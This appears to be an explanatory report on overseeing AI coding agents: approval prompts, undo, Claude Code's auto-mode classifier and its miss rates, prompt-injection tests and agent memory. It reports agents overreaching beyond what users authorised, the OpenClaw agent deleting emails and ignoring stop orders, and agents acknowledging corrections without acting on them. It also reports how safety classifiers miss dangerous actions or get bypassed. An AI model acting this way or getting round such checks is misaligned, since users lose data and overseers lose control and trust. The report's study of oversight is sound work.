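If prompts fail because they give too little information, better evidence might help. In the survey, developers who inspected diffs were less likely to carelessly approve four types of action, including destructive commands and changes to live systems. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check, and they propose that agents preview which files or resources an action will touch. But the survey result may only mean that careful people are more likely to read diffs.

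*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) gives some reason for doubt. In its experiment, an interface that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped participants find errors faster and made them more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change. They were checking answers to questions, so a preview of files to be deleted could work better. Still, more confidence without more accuracy would be a bad result for someone deciding whether to approve an action.

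### Undoing instead of approving

Some approvals are unnecessary when actions can be undone. In the example above, the programmer spent three and a half hours on prompts for each harmful action stopped. That is far more time than the prompts save if the damage takes ten minutes to undo, but it is well spent if the action would have wiped the order database. A reliable undo also lets the programmer judge the result once instead of predicting the effects of 200 separate commands.

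Claude Code saves copies of files in checkpoints, one for each user message, and keeps the copies for the 100 most recent checkpoints. From a menu, the user can restore the code, the conversation or both. Anthropic lists several gaps. The checkpoints cover edits made with the agent's own file-editing tools but not changes made by shell commands, which can do some of the worst damage. They also miss most edits by subagents (helpers the main agent starts) and normally miss changes made outside the session.

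Someone also has to notice the mistake in time to undo it. By default, Claude Code deletes the file copies about 30 days after a session last saved one, and the accounts department might not look at the old orders until the end of the quarter. Of 175 developers who told Wu and colleagues what would persuade them to give agents more autonomy, 66% wanted agents to do the work reliably and 19% wanted to be able to undo the agents' actions.

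### A second model as approver

The remaining proposal is to have another model handle routine approvals. Anthropic calls its version auto mode, and according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, it is the default in current versions of Claude Code in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. Auto mode first applies the user's own permission rules, which decide whether some actions can go ahead. It then generally allows reading files and editing ordinary files inside the project without approval. Almost everything else, mostly shell commands and network access, goes to a separate model called the classifier, which blocks actions that look dangerous or exceed what the user asked for.

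The classifier works in two stages. A quick yes-or-no check errs on the side of blocking, and only the actions it flags go through a slower check with written reasoning. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, because Anthropic did not want the agent to persuade the classifier to approve an action. When an action is blocked, the agent receives a reason and looks for a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user sees ordinary approval prompts again.

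Anthropic has published these error rates:

| Test | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions by agents working for Anthropic staff | 10,000 | 0.4% wrongly blocked |
| Real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised | 52 | 17% missed |
| Invented attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% missed |
| The dangerous commands shown to paid testers (August 2026) | 1,053 | 11% missed; the testers missed 86% |

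The 17% matters most for everyday use because it comes from real sessions in which an agent overreached while trying to help. The sample had only 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic has improved auto mode since it published the figures in the first three rows, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

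If the rates carried over to the web shop, auto mode would stop the harmful action on about nine days in ten and wrongly block, on average, fewer than one of the 199 harmless actions each day. It would do far better than the tired programmer and about as well as the one who spends 100 minutes reading.

The August evaluation included three other tests:

- Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, against 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users had chosen their own mode, and a rate among flagged sessions says little about sessions in general.
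- Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it.
- Trajectory Labs, another outside firm, tested prompt injection, in which someone hides malicious instructions in material that the agent reads. None of 720 attempts succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded with auto mode off, so nearly all of that resistance came from the models themselves.

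OpenAI's equivalent for Codex, Auto-review, reviews only requests to leave the sandbox. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for a human about 200 times less often with Auto-review than with manual approval. Auto-review approved 99.1% of real requests and refused 90.3% of invented cases in which an agent overstepped. The researchers do not expect such a system ever to give firm guarantees.

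In March, the software developer and blogger Willison (2026) objected that any protection relying on AI is non-deterministic, so nobody can be certain how it will treat a given action. Willison prefers a sandbox that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules. After the August evaluation, Willison agreed that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't produce safe behaviour, but noted that auto mode had let through 11% of dangerous commands and asked for more independent confirmation of the prompt-injection results. Later that month, Willison reported that an outside security researcher had bypassed auto mode.

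*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), published in November, provides independent evidence of a different weakness. The researchers gave Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as an instruction to clear out old files that didn't say whose. When the agents proposed actions outside the intended scope, Claude Code's checker approved 13 of 24, Qwen Code's 28 of 35 and Codex's 78 of 84. Stronger checking models brought no real improvement. Claude Code's checker approved fewer of these actions with a stronger model, but only because that model declined to give a verdict, which the harness treats as a block.

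These tests measure something different from Anthropic's, so their much worse rates are not directly comparable. In 132 of the 143 cases, neither the request nor anything the agent had read included the rule that the action broke, so a careful person with the same information might also have approved it. When the researchers added a sentence specifying which items the agent could touch, the miss rates on repeated checks fell from 67–92% to 8–26%, and the checkers blocked fewer legitimate actions. With the added sentence, the agents also proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 new runs. However, the researchers took those sentences from the answer key, and a real user may not know in advance which limits will matter.

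An agent could find out by asking, but auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions, so the original request matters more. If the programmer types "do not touch stored orders", the classifier treats it as a reason to block matching actions, even ones that its default rules would allow. But the classifier rereads this limit from the conversation at every check, so the limit can be lost if compaction removes the message. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic advises adding a deny rule, which the harness enforces whatever the conversation contains.

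## How lessons are stored and brought back in later sessions

A deny rule suits a fixed limit, such as a folder the agent must never write to, but most of what users teach an agent is less clear-cut. The programmer in the web shop may want order times in the shop's time zone, or old orders left alone because the accounts department relies on them. Software can rarely enforce such wishes, so the agent can follow them in a later session only if they are stored as text and loaded into its context.

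Suppose the programmer tells the agent, "You rewrote stored orders. Accounts needs those unchanged." To keep the lesson, the agent first has to notice that it applies beyond the current task. It then writes a note and organises it, for instance by adding a line to an index. A month later, during a task about refunds, the agent has to recognise that refunds involve stored orders and retrieve the note, which the harness places in the context. If the accounts team moves to another system, somebody should revise the note, and once the shop has retired the old records, somebody should delete it.

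If any of the first five steps fails, the lesson is lost. If each step worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, the note would reach the refund task only 59% of the time (0.9⁵). If an outdated note isn't revised or deleted, the agent keeps using a lesson that is no longer true. The agent may also read a correct note and not follow it.

### How compaction loses an instruction

A lesson can disappear even before the session ends if compaction leaves it out of the summary. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* (2025) describes how the model in Claude Code keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and details of the code in that summary, drops redundant tool output, and continues with the summary and the five files it opened most recently. The guide advises developers to have the summary keep too much at first and then trim it, because a detail may not seem important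 until later. A gentler method removes only the raw results of old tool calls.

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to go through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. OpenClaw carries out tasks on a person's own computer. Willison quotes the instruction as ending "don't action until I tell you to". The same request had worked on a small test inbox, but the real one was so large that it triggered compaction of the conversation, and by Yue's account the resulting summary left the instruction out. The agent began clearing old mail and continued even though Yue sent three orders to stop between 6:01 and 6:03 p.m.

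Accounts differ on the damage. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), an entry in the organisation's incident monitor, reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails and that Yue had to intervene physically. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* describes only an attempt to delete them. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, and that she wondered whether she had missed one.

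Yue's explanation is plausible, since a summary of thousands of emails could easily omit one sentence. But it doesn't explain why the agent ignored the later orders, which were new messages. If the instruction had also been saved in a file that the harness reloads after compaction, it would have returned to the context, though only a permission setting could have blocked the deletions outright.

Longer contexts would postpone compaction, but Anthropic doesn't expect them to solve the problem. Its guide reports that every model recalls information less accurately as the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in its context grows. Part of the reason is that the model relates each token to every other one, so doubling the context's length roughly quadruples the number of relationships the model has to track. The decline is gradual, and newer models may handle long contexts better than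 those of 2025.

Whether an instruction survives compaction in Claude Code depends on where the user put it. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the harness rereads the project's main instruction file from disk back into the context after compaction. Instruction files in subfolders return when the agent next reads a file in that folder. An instruction that the user gave only in conversation has no copy on disk, so it survives only if the compaction summary includes it.

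### Four forms of storage

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (November 2026) divides an agent's memory into layers. 박정환's Korean guide to that research, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (2026), explains what each layer holds and how a later session uses it. The drawbacks in the last column of this table follow from how each form works.

| Form | What it holds | How a later session gets it | What it costs |
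|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | Everything the user, the agent and the tools produced | The agent searches or rereads them | Nothing extra to write, but a lot of reading to find one remark |
| Notes | Rules, plans and observations that the agent judged worth keeping | The agent opens the relevant file | Little to store or read, but the agent has to judge well at the time |
| Linked reference pages | What many sessions or documents contain about a topic | The agent follows links from page to page | Many sessions of work to build and maintain |
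| Text loaded at every start | A few rules and an index to the rest | The harness adds it automatically | Space in every session, including those where it is irrelevant |

A lesson is safest in text that loads automatically, because the agent gets it even if nothing prompts a search. Such text also uses the most tokens over time. At about four characters per token, 25 kilobytes of English is roughly 6,000 tokens, which the model has to process even for a task as small as changing a font size. Any error in the text is also loaded into every session.

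Transcripts are the only complete record. If the programmer and the agent later disagree about what the programmer said about stored orders, they can settle it with the transcript but not with a note.

Anthropic recommends loading a little text in advance and letting the agent look up the rest. Searching during a task is slower than having the text ready, and an agent that searches badly can fill its context with useless results.

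### Instruction files in Claude Code

Claude Code stores lessons in instruction files named CLAUDE.md, which people write, and in a separate folder of notes, which the agent writes. Anthropic suggests that users add a line to an instruction file when they notice Claude making the same mistake a second time, or when they type a correction they already typed in the previous session.

The files differ in scope, and Claude Code loads the broadest first.

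| File, in load order | Usual author | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation policy | IT department | Every session on the organisation's machines; users cannot exclude it |
| User file | The user | All of that person's projects |
| Project file | The team | Everyone who works on the project |
| Local file | The user | That person's work on one project |

Claude Code combines these files rather than replacing one with another. If the company's file has a rule to give order times in Greenwich time and the project's file has a rule to use the shop's own time zone, the model reads both. Anthropic says project rules take priority over personal ones because they load later, but it also warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between conflicting rules. Load order is therefore an unreliable way to resolve a conflict, and the team would do better to remove one of the rules.

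A team can also attach a rule to particular files, so that it loads only when the agent reads one of them. This saves space, but the agent can miss a rule it needs. For example, if the rule about stored orders is attached to the folder with the order-handling code, an agent that changes the database with a single command, without opening any file in that folder, would never receive the rule.

Claude Code loads an instruction file in full unless it is larger than 4 megabytes, but Anthropic recommends fewer than 200 lines because Claude follows longer files less closely. Splitting a long file into several that load together doesn't help, since the model still reads all of them. Many other companies' agents read a file named AGENTS.md, which Claude Code ignores unless its own instruction file, CLAUDE.md, imports it.

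### The notes Claude Code writes for itself

Claude Code also takes notes without being asked, unless the user turns this off. It sorts them into four types, shown here with examples from the web shop:

- **User:** the person's role, expertise and preferences. "Knows databases well, new to the payment code."
- **Feedback:** corrections, and approaches the person has confirmed. "Never rewrite stored orders; accounts needs them unchanged."
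- **Project:** current work, deadlines and decisions that the code doesn't show. "No releases in the last week of the quarter."
- **Reference:** where to find information outside the project. "Customer complaints are in the support team's tracker."

Claude doesn't record anything it could work out from the code, including how it fixed a bug, or anything an instruction file already covers. It wouldn't record the time-zone repair, but it should record the remark about accounts, which doesn't appear in the code.

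Each note has its own file, and a file called MEMORY.md lists them, one line per note. Only this index loads at the start of a session, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes. Claude opens the other files when it thinks it needs them, so the wording of each line in the index matters. "Never rewrite stored orders" would work even if Claude never opened the note, while "feedback about orders" would give it little reason to open the note during a task about refunds. When the index grows past the limit, the harness still saves it but returns an error with an instruction to shorten it, because the lines beyond the limit won't load next time.

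These notes are also stored on only one computer, where all copies of the same project share them. They aren't available to colleagues, on a second laptop or in cloud sessions, and most of the helper agents that Claude starts don't receive them either. A programmer who types "remember never to change stored orders" adds a private note, so a colleague's agent could still change those orders. To give the rule to the whole team, the programmer has to ask Claude to add it to the project's CLAUDE.md.

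The notes are plain text, and the command `/memory` opens the folder so that the user can read, edit or delete them. The harness shows a message such as "Saved 2 memories" when Claude writes notes, and it stamps most notes with the date of the last change. The command `/context` lists the instruction files that loaded. When an agent has broken a rule, it helps to check this list first, because a file can exist on disk without being loaded into the session.

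### Deciding what to write down

An agent that takes notes has to judge what will matter before it knows what comes next. In November research, Anthropic tested how well successive Claude models do this, using a task from Continual Learning Bench. The agent answers a series of questions by searching a database, and each question starts a new session. After answering, it learns the correct answer and can write a note for later sessions.

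An agent that learns well from a wrong answer would record it, guess the cause, check the guess and save the result as a rule. *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a detailed account by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, describes how many of these steps several models completed. Sonnet 4.6 left scattered files of unchecked guesses. Opus 4.7 kept a single reference document and marked which facts it had verified. Opus 5 was the first to complete every step, and most of its entries contained a rule, the evidence for it, and warnings about mistakes to avoid.

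박정환 gives the average scores with and without memory:

| Model | Without memory | With memory | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.564 | About 0.82 | About 0.26 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 | 0.189 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 | 0.183 |

Memory helped all three models a great deal, but the newest ones didn't gain the most. They started higher and finished at nearly the same score as Opus 5, perhaps because few questions remained that better notes could help with. The test also makes learning easier than it is in ordinary work, because the agent receives the correct answer every time, while the programmer in the web shop corrects only the mistakes they notice.

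The older Sonnet 4.6 already had the notes but often failed to retrieve them. It read them before answering less than half the time, while Sonnet 5 read its notes nine times in ten without a reminder. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.6 to read its notes first and check its guesses, its score nearly doubled. *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep* (Lorica, 2026) reports what appears to be the same result, a rise from 0.364 to 0.641.

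Stricter instructions hurt stronger models in at least one case. When the researchers told Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 to record only failures, both lost most of the benefit of having memory, presumably because the rule kept them from saving correct answers and methods that worked. Anthropic now gives its most capable models only brief guidance, which is to write a note when someone asks for one or when something is clearly worth keeping. One harmful rule doesn't show that all rules are harmful, though, and a company that wants its agents to record particular decisions may still have good reason to tell them to.

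### 413 files against ten

The researchers also had Claude play *Pokémon Red*, a video game that takes many hours and requires long-term planning. They compared two models' notes after about 10,000 steps. Sonnet 3.7, released in early 2025, had written 413 files in 225 folders and earned one badge, the game's measure of progress. Fable 5 had written ten files, including a main file outside its two folders, and earned four badges.

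Sonnet 3.7 had made a file for every battle, every object it picked up and every character it met. These notes kept going out of date as the game changed, and the model spent more and more of its effort managing them. At around step 10,000 it began a fourth set of main folders. Over the next 17 steps it created six files and deleted nine, and made no move in the game.

Fable 5 saved its current goal, routes, rules it had worked out, and plans for important battles. It left out anything the screen already showed, such as the player's position and money, much as Claude Code leaves out anything it can find in the code.

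The comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the notes, because Fable 5 is a far more capable model and would probably have played better whatever notes it had. Giving Sonnet 3.7 a copy of Fable 5's files would be a more direct test. Not all of Fable 5's rules were well founded, either. After seven failed attempts to catch one creature, the model changed the rhythm of its button presses, succeeded at once, and recorded the new rhythm as a method for next time. One success after seven failures could easily be luck, but in a later session the model would read the note as an established rule.

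### Finding a note again

As memory grows, finding the right note becomes harder. Lorica describes an agent framework that had stored a rule for every recurring puzzle in a test. The framework chose six entries to load before receiving the puzzle, and they included the right rule in only 40 of the 154 cases where one existed, or about a quarter.

Linked reference pages, which Anthropic calls a wiki, are one way to make stored knowledge easier to find. Its researchers tried this on about 350,000 files from Stainless, a software company that Anthropic bought in May 2026. Opus 5 agents read the files and wrote linked pages over 128 sessions, each continuing from the last. Other sessions then answered 25 questions about the files. According to 机器之心, the answers met 53% of the grading criteria with search alone, 48% with the finished wiki alone, and 61% with both. Using both also took about 20,000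 fewer tokens per question than search alone.

So the wiki worked as an addition to search, not a replacement for it. The eight-point gain is uncertain because it comes from only 25 questions, and the savings have to exceed what it took to run the 128 sessions that built the pages. A wiki is more likely to be worthwhile for a large company whose agents consult the same files every day than for the web shop.

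Whether a wiki helps also depends on the question. Agents with a wiki met 87% of the criteria on 24 questions about company mergers, compared with 73% for agents with search alone. More than half of those questions required information from several documents. On another legal task, where a single document usually contained the answer, the wiki made no clear difference. A wiki can also be longer than its sources, as when Claude built one of 203 kilobytes from ten documents totalling 115 kilobytes.

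Several agents writing to the same memory can damage it. In one test, agents filling in a shared table of contract terms overwrote each other's entries, and the finished brief contained only 41 of 57 required facts. Claude studied the failures and rewrote the instructions to give each contract its own page, written by one agent and quoting the terms word for word. Lorica reports that the new version captured all 57 facts, but Claude had revised the instructions for this same task, so a new set of contracts would be a fairer test. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, which describes its hosted service for running agents, says that several agents can use the same store without overwriting each other, though giving each page a single author would still be wise.

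### A memory built from dated facts

*MindMemOS* (2026), by a team at Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, breaks what it learns into records instead of keeping free-text notes as Claude Code does. Each record has three parts: an entity, a property of that entity, and a time. In the web shop, the entity might be "stored orders", the property "whether agents may change them", and the time the date of the programmer's remark. If the answer changes, the system adds a new record to a timeline and keeps the old one as history.

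To find a record, MindMemOS runs two searches. One matches words, and the other compares meanings, so that "refund" might find a note about orders. The system then merges the two ranked lists by a method called reciprocal rank fusion, which in its usual form gives each record the score

score = 1 / (k + r₁) + 1 / (k + r₂)

where r₁ and r₂ are the record's positions in the two lists and k is a constant, often 60. A record in third place on both lists scores 0.0317, slightly more than one that comes first on one list and tenth on the other, at 0.0307. The method therefore favours records on which both searches agree.

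MindMemOS also handles corrections differently. After a session, a separate process looks for places where the user corrected the agent and sorts each correction by how long it should last:

- "Skip the slow tests this time" applies only to the current task, so the system doesn't store it as a new memory.
- "When you work on payments, show me the plan first" applies in one kind of situation, and the system stores that condition with it.
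- "Accounts needs old orders unchanged" holds for the long term.

The process then adds, changes or deletes a record, or does nothing. If an earlier session wrongly stored a one-off remark as a permanent rule, a later correction can remove it. Sorting after the session has an advantage over taking notes during it, because by then it may be clearer whether the user meant a remark as a general rule. The paper's experiments test how well the system answers questions and improves its procedures, but not how often it sorts a correction into the right group.

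On LOCOMO, a test of questions about long conversations, MindMemOS answered 94.0% correctly and the next best system answered 93.1%. Both scores are high, but remembering what someone said is easier than recognising that it applies to a new task.

### Reviewing old sessions offline

A note can be wrong from the beginning, and an agent that trusts its notes has little reason to question it. Several companies now have agents review old sessions between tasks, compare their notes with the transcripts, and correct or merge the notes, which engineers call dreaming. Anthropic announced dreaming for its hosted agents on May 6, 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents 'dream' so they don't sleep* (2026).

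In the Pokémon experiment, Claude recorded an error that needed repair. The player has to cross a mountain from west to east, and Claude used a building near the western entrance as a landmark, but wrote that it stood on the eastern side. When Claude next left the building, it thought it had already crossed the mountain and recorded that part of the game as finished. It then walked off a one-way ledge that led back to an earlier route. The navigation tool didn't show the ledge, so Claude concluded that it had gone too far west and tried again. After the third fall it suggested stopping, but an automatic reply told it to continue. It retreated to an earlier town and never reached the next city.

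The researchers then ran a dreaming session on the same notes. Claude compared them with the transcripts, found the mistake and rewrote the note. In a new run with the corrected notes, the agent went straight back to the mountain and reached the city.

This is one case, and the researchers chose a set of notes that they knew contained an error. It doesn't show how often dreaming finds errors that nobody suspects, or how often it introduces new ones. Dreaming also can't correct an error unless the transcripts contradict it. If the programmer had mistakenly told the agent that accounts no longer needed the old orders, the transcript would have matched the note and the error would have stayed.

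*MindMemOS* describes a process called dreaming, which gathers the records about one entity, looks for duplicates and conflicts, and archives records that newer ones replace. In tests on questions about facts that later statements contradicted, dreaming raised accuracy from 54.5% to 58.5% with GPT-5-mini and from 37.7% to 45.9% with the older GPT-4o-mini. It also moved about a fifth of the active records into the archive. Even after dreaming, GPT-5-mini correctly answered only 25% of questions that required combining several facts.

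The researchers removed the dates from the records that the model read when answering, to test whether dreaming alone could resolve the conflicts. This probably exaggerates the benefit, because in normal use a model could often tell from the dates which record was newer. The test also counts the latest statement as true by definition. In one example, the memory contained two claims about what the artist Nobuhiro Watsuki is famous for. Before dreaming, the model answered with the manga series *Rurouni Kenshin*, which is correct in real life. After dreaming, it named an American cartoon because that claim had come later, and the test scored this as an improvement. Preferring the latest statement works when a user has changed their mind, but not when the latest statement is a mistake.

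Dreaming can also keep the automatically loaded text short by moving details into separate files and linking to them. Otherwise, someone who relies on a 200-line index would have to do this by hand.

### Deleting a lesson

*The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a survey of 435 papers on long-running agents, which found that researchers focus more on accumulating and retrieving information than on controlling or discarding it.

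In Claude Code, notes stay until the user or Claude deletes them, but the harness deletes transcripts after a set period. A note can therefore remain after the only record that could show it was wrong is gone. If Claude misunderstood the programmer's remark about accounts, it would have to find the mistake in a dreaming session before the harness deletes the transcript.

Anthropic's hosted service keeps more history. The company's *Using agent memory* explains that every change to a memory creates a permanent version, so a developer can see what the agent wrote and restore an earlier state. This makes bad edits easier to undo but information harder to erase completely. If an agent saves a customer's password in a note, deleting the note leaves the password in earlier versions, so the developer has to remove it there too.

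## Turning a correction into a rule the agent follows

A note can stay in memory for months and still be useless, either because it misstates what the user wanted or because the agent reads it and carries on as before. Suppose the programmer in the web shop finds a debugging script and a file of invented orders in the project folder and types, "Clean up the temporary files before you finish." The agent has to work out several things that this sentence leaves open:

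- Whether it is a correction. At the start of a task, the same words would be an ordinary instruction. Here they follow a mistake, so they may also matter for later work.
- What the programmer wants done. "Temporary files" could mean only the files that the agent created, or anything in the folder that looks disposable, including the programmer's own scratch notes.
- Whether the request should last beyond this task.
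- Where it applies, which could be the web shop, all of the programmer's projects, or everyone on the team.
- What exceptions it has. A new test may need the invented orders, or the programmer may have asked to see a log file.

If the agent stores too narrow a rule, the programmer has to repeat the correction, but if the rule is too broad, the agent may delete files that somebody needs.

### What a second correction reveals

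The programmer's later behaviour can help to settle where the rule applies. Suppose that after the first remark, the agent's best guess is a 70% chance that the programmer meant only this project and a 30% chance that they meant every project. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) The agent then leaves temporary files in a second project, and the programmer objects there too. Someone who wants clean folders everywhere would object perhaps 80% of the time. Someone who cared only about the web shop would rarely object elsewhere, say 10% of the time. Bayes' rule weighs each possibility by how well it predicted what happened:

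P(everywhere | second correction) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.77

One more correction has raised the probability of "everywhere" from 30% to 77%. If the programmer had said nothing about the files in the second project, the same calculation would have lowered it to 9%, assuming the programmer always sees the files. If they notice the files only half the time, silence would lower it only to 21%. People often miss what an agent has done, so silence is weak evidence that they approve.

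Whether 77% is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. If deleting a needed file is ten times as bad as leaving an unneeded one, the agent should apply the rule everywhere only when the probability exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. A correction in a third project would raise the probability to 96%. Until then, the agent could ask, or follow a safer version of the rule and delete only files it created. The programmer could also remove the uncertainty by typing "in all my projects" in the first correction.

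The systems described below don't calculate such probabilities. They have a language model judge the scope from the user's words.

### Learning from edits, and applying it too widely

People also correct an agent without comment, by editing what it wrote. In *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 summarise documents and write emails for a simulated user, also played by GPT-4. The simulated user's preferences depended on the kind of document, with bullet points for encyclopedia pages and a children's story for news articles. The writing model was not told which kind of document it had.

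Their method, CIPHER, had the model briefly describe the preference that would explain each edit, and stored the description with a numerical representation of the document. For a new document, it retrieved the descriptions stored with the most similar earlier documents and combined them. The researchers measured the user's effort as the number of tokens added, deleted or replaced. Across 200 documents, CIPHER reduced this effort by 31% for summaries and 73% for emails, compared with an agent that learned nothing.

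Two simpler methods inferred a single preference for all documents. They reduced editing for emails, but for summaries they required 20% and 35% more editing than no learning at all, so applying a lesson in the wrong place can be worse than forgetting it. *RLVF* (2024) found a similar problem when training models on feedback worded as a user might say it. Each of its 100 pieces of feedback applied only in some situations, but existing methods also changed the model's answers where the feedback was irrelevant. A training method designed to limit this reduced the problem substantially, though the model followed the feedback slightly less well where it did apply.

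Agents with long-term memory still have trouble with scope. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested personal assistants on four simulated users over 99 sessions covering four months of work and private life. The users revealed their preferences, such as how much the agent should explain and whether it should ask before acting, only through their reactions. Agents without memory chose the preferred setting 49.6% of the time, compared with 45.2% for random guessing. A file of notes raised this to 59.2%, while three systems that searched a memory store brought almost no improvement.

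The notes often recorded a preference without its context. In 18 cases, a user wanted one thing at work and another in private. Agents with the notes file got both right 14.4% of the time, compared with 21.8% for agents with no memory, though with so few cases the difference could be chance. One user asked in a private session to handle one task at a time. The memory recorded this as a general rule, and most of the models then applied it at work, where the user preferred something else.

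### Rules that load and go unfollowed

Even a correctly scoped rule may have no effect. Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, compared the instruction files of 268 software projects with 6,541 changes that agents had made in them. They had a model write a short checking program for each instruction, and could test 2,053 instructions against at least one relevant change. The average compliance rate was 59.8%. Agents followed 54.4% of the tested instructions in every change checked, 37.3% in none, and the remaining 8.3% in some.

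The evidence for each rule is thin, so this split may not mean that agents either accept a rule or ignore it. Half of the instructions had three relevant changes or fewer, and about a quarter had only one, which can only produce a score of 0% or 100%. The researchers also judged that 27 of a sample of 94 checking programs did not test the instruction properly, often because they treated an example in the instruction as a requirement. That error makes agents look less compliant than they were. Other programs had the opposite effect because they counted a change as compliant when they found no evidence either way. The 59.8% is best read as a rough estimate, and it leaves out rules such as "run the style checker", which leave no trace in the finished files.

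*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) gives firmer evidence about when agents lose track of a rule. In a controlled experiment, McMillan gave Claude Code an easy instruction to begin every new or modified function (a named block of code) with the comment `// @tracked`. Without the instruction, no model wrote the comment. With it, Claude Sonnet 4.6 complied in 60% to 68% of functions, whether the configuration file had 25 lines or 500 and wherever in the file the instruction appeared.

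McMillan's result does not support Anthropic's advice to keep instruction files short, at least for files of up to 500 lines. But the experiment tested one simple rule surrounded by filler, so a long file full of demanding rules could still work less well than a short one.

Compliance did fall during a session. Each additional function the agent wrote lowered the odds of compliance by 5.6% on average. At that rate, a rule followed 68% of the time at first would be followed about 54% of the time ten functions later. The decline wasn't steady, and one of the three longer tasks showed no overall decline. McMillan noticed the pattern only while analysing the data and calls for independent replication. The kind of task mattered more than anything about the file. Agents complied in 71% of functions when building a new page and 45% when reorganising an existing menu.

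Old habits can also override a rule that the agent has just read. When Li and colleagues told the agents exactly which setting a user preferred, the agents selected it at least 96% of the time. For five of the settings, however, only 59% of the replies followed the preference well. One model selected the setting that hides its reasoning, then gave three reasons under the heading "Why that day:". *Know It, Act on It* (2026) likewise found that agents sometimes retrieved a preference but failed to act on it, and describes this as a particular risk with health and emotional preferences.

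Users may not notice such lapses. In an experiment with 123 participants, *MemoSync* (2026) compared how much people thought the agent had used its stored notes with how much it really had. On a five-point scale, the two differed by about 0.4 points when participants could only inspect the notes. The difference fell to 0.19 when the interface also marked which notes the agent had used for each action and afterwards checked whether it had followed them.

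### How often agents repeat a corrected mistake

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, used one person's real corrections to measure the gap between having a rule and following it. They extracted 142 records from 32 long transcripts, which covered about two months of work with coding agents. In each record, a correction could be matched with something the agent had done wrong. They turned 19 records into test tasks, removing the user's preference from each request, and used the other 123 as the source of stored corrections. The tasks contained 29 checks, such as whether debugging files remained in the folder at the end. Six models attempted the tasks under five conditions.

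| What the agent had | Average compliance |
|---|---|
| No rules | 31.6% |
| Up to five memories retrieved by Mem0 | 42.5% |
| All 29 rules as text | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules as text | 54.0% |
| Relevant rules with stated scope, plus checks on the work | 70.1% |

Mem0 is a widely used memory system that extracts statements from conversations and searches them when a new task arrives. With Mem0, the agents' compliance rate was a little less than halfway between the rates with no rules and with all of them. Better retrieval might have raised compliance further, but only to about 55%, the rate when every rule was already in the context.

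Retrieval falls short partly because a search returns text that resembles the task. A request to add discount codes doesn't resemble a remark about temporary files, even though the remark applies to that task too. Li and colleagues found that a usable preference reached the agent in only 7 of 334 cases with the three search-based memories, compared with 60 of 111 with the notes file. In two cases they traced in detail, all the systems had stored the preference, but the searches returned records of past events instead.

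A memory that the search finds may still be hard to act on. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, Mem0 stores the user's preference for having debugging files removed, but no test for whether the folder is clean. The researchers also saw agents acknowledge a correction, or even repeat it in their plan, and then finish without carrying it out. Other agents recognised the rule but treated it as less important than completing the task.

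The rules in the last row also stated when they applied and what counted as compliance, so the rise from 54.0% to 70.1% does not measure the effect of checking alone. All 29 checks came from one user's habits, so other people's corrections could give quite different rates. The one-point difference between giving agents all the rules and giving them only the relevant ones is about two judgments out of 174.

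### From a remark to a check

The system that Zhou and colleagues built, also called TellOnce, leaves the model's weights alone. It works in the background while the user and the agent carry on:

1. **Detect.** A model reads the user's new message by itself and flags it if it might contain a lesson for later tasks. When in doubt, it flags the message.
2. **Interpret.** The model reads roughly the last 10,000 characters of the session to find out what the remark refers to. It records what the user rejected, what they still accept and what they may want in future, with exact quotations.
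3. **Set the scope.** The model decides whether the request should last and where it applies. "For this refactor only, add no dependencies" produces no lasting rule. "In this project, do not add new dependencies" produces a project rule at once, with no need for a second complaint. If the meaning is unclear, the system searches the session for up to five relevant passages and tries once more. If that fails, it stores no active rule.
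4. **Reconcile.** The model compares the request with the existing rules and keeps, revises, replaces or adds to them. It attaches an exception to the rule it modifies, and removes a requirement only if the user has explicitly withdrawn it.
5. **Write a check.** The model specifies what evidence to examine, at what stage, and what counts as a violation. Some rules need only ordinary code, while others need a model to judge them. A clear rule with no reliable check remains as written guidance, and an ambiguous one stays switched off.
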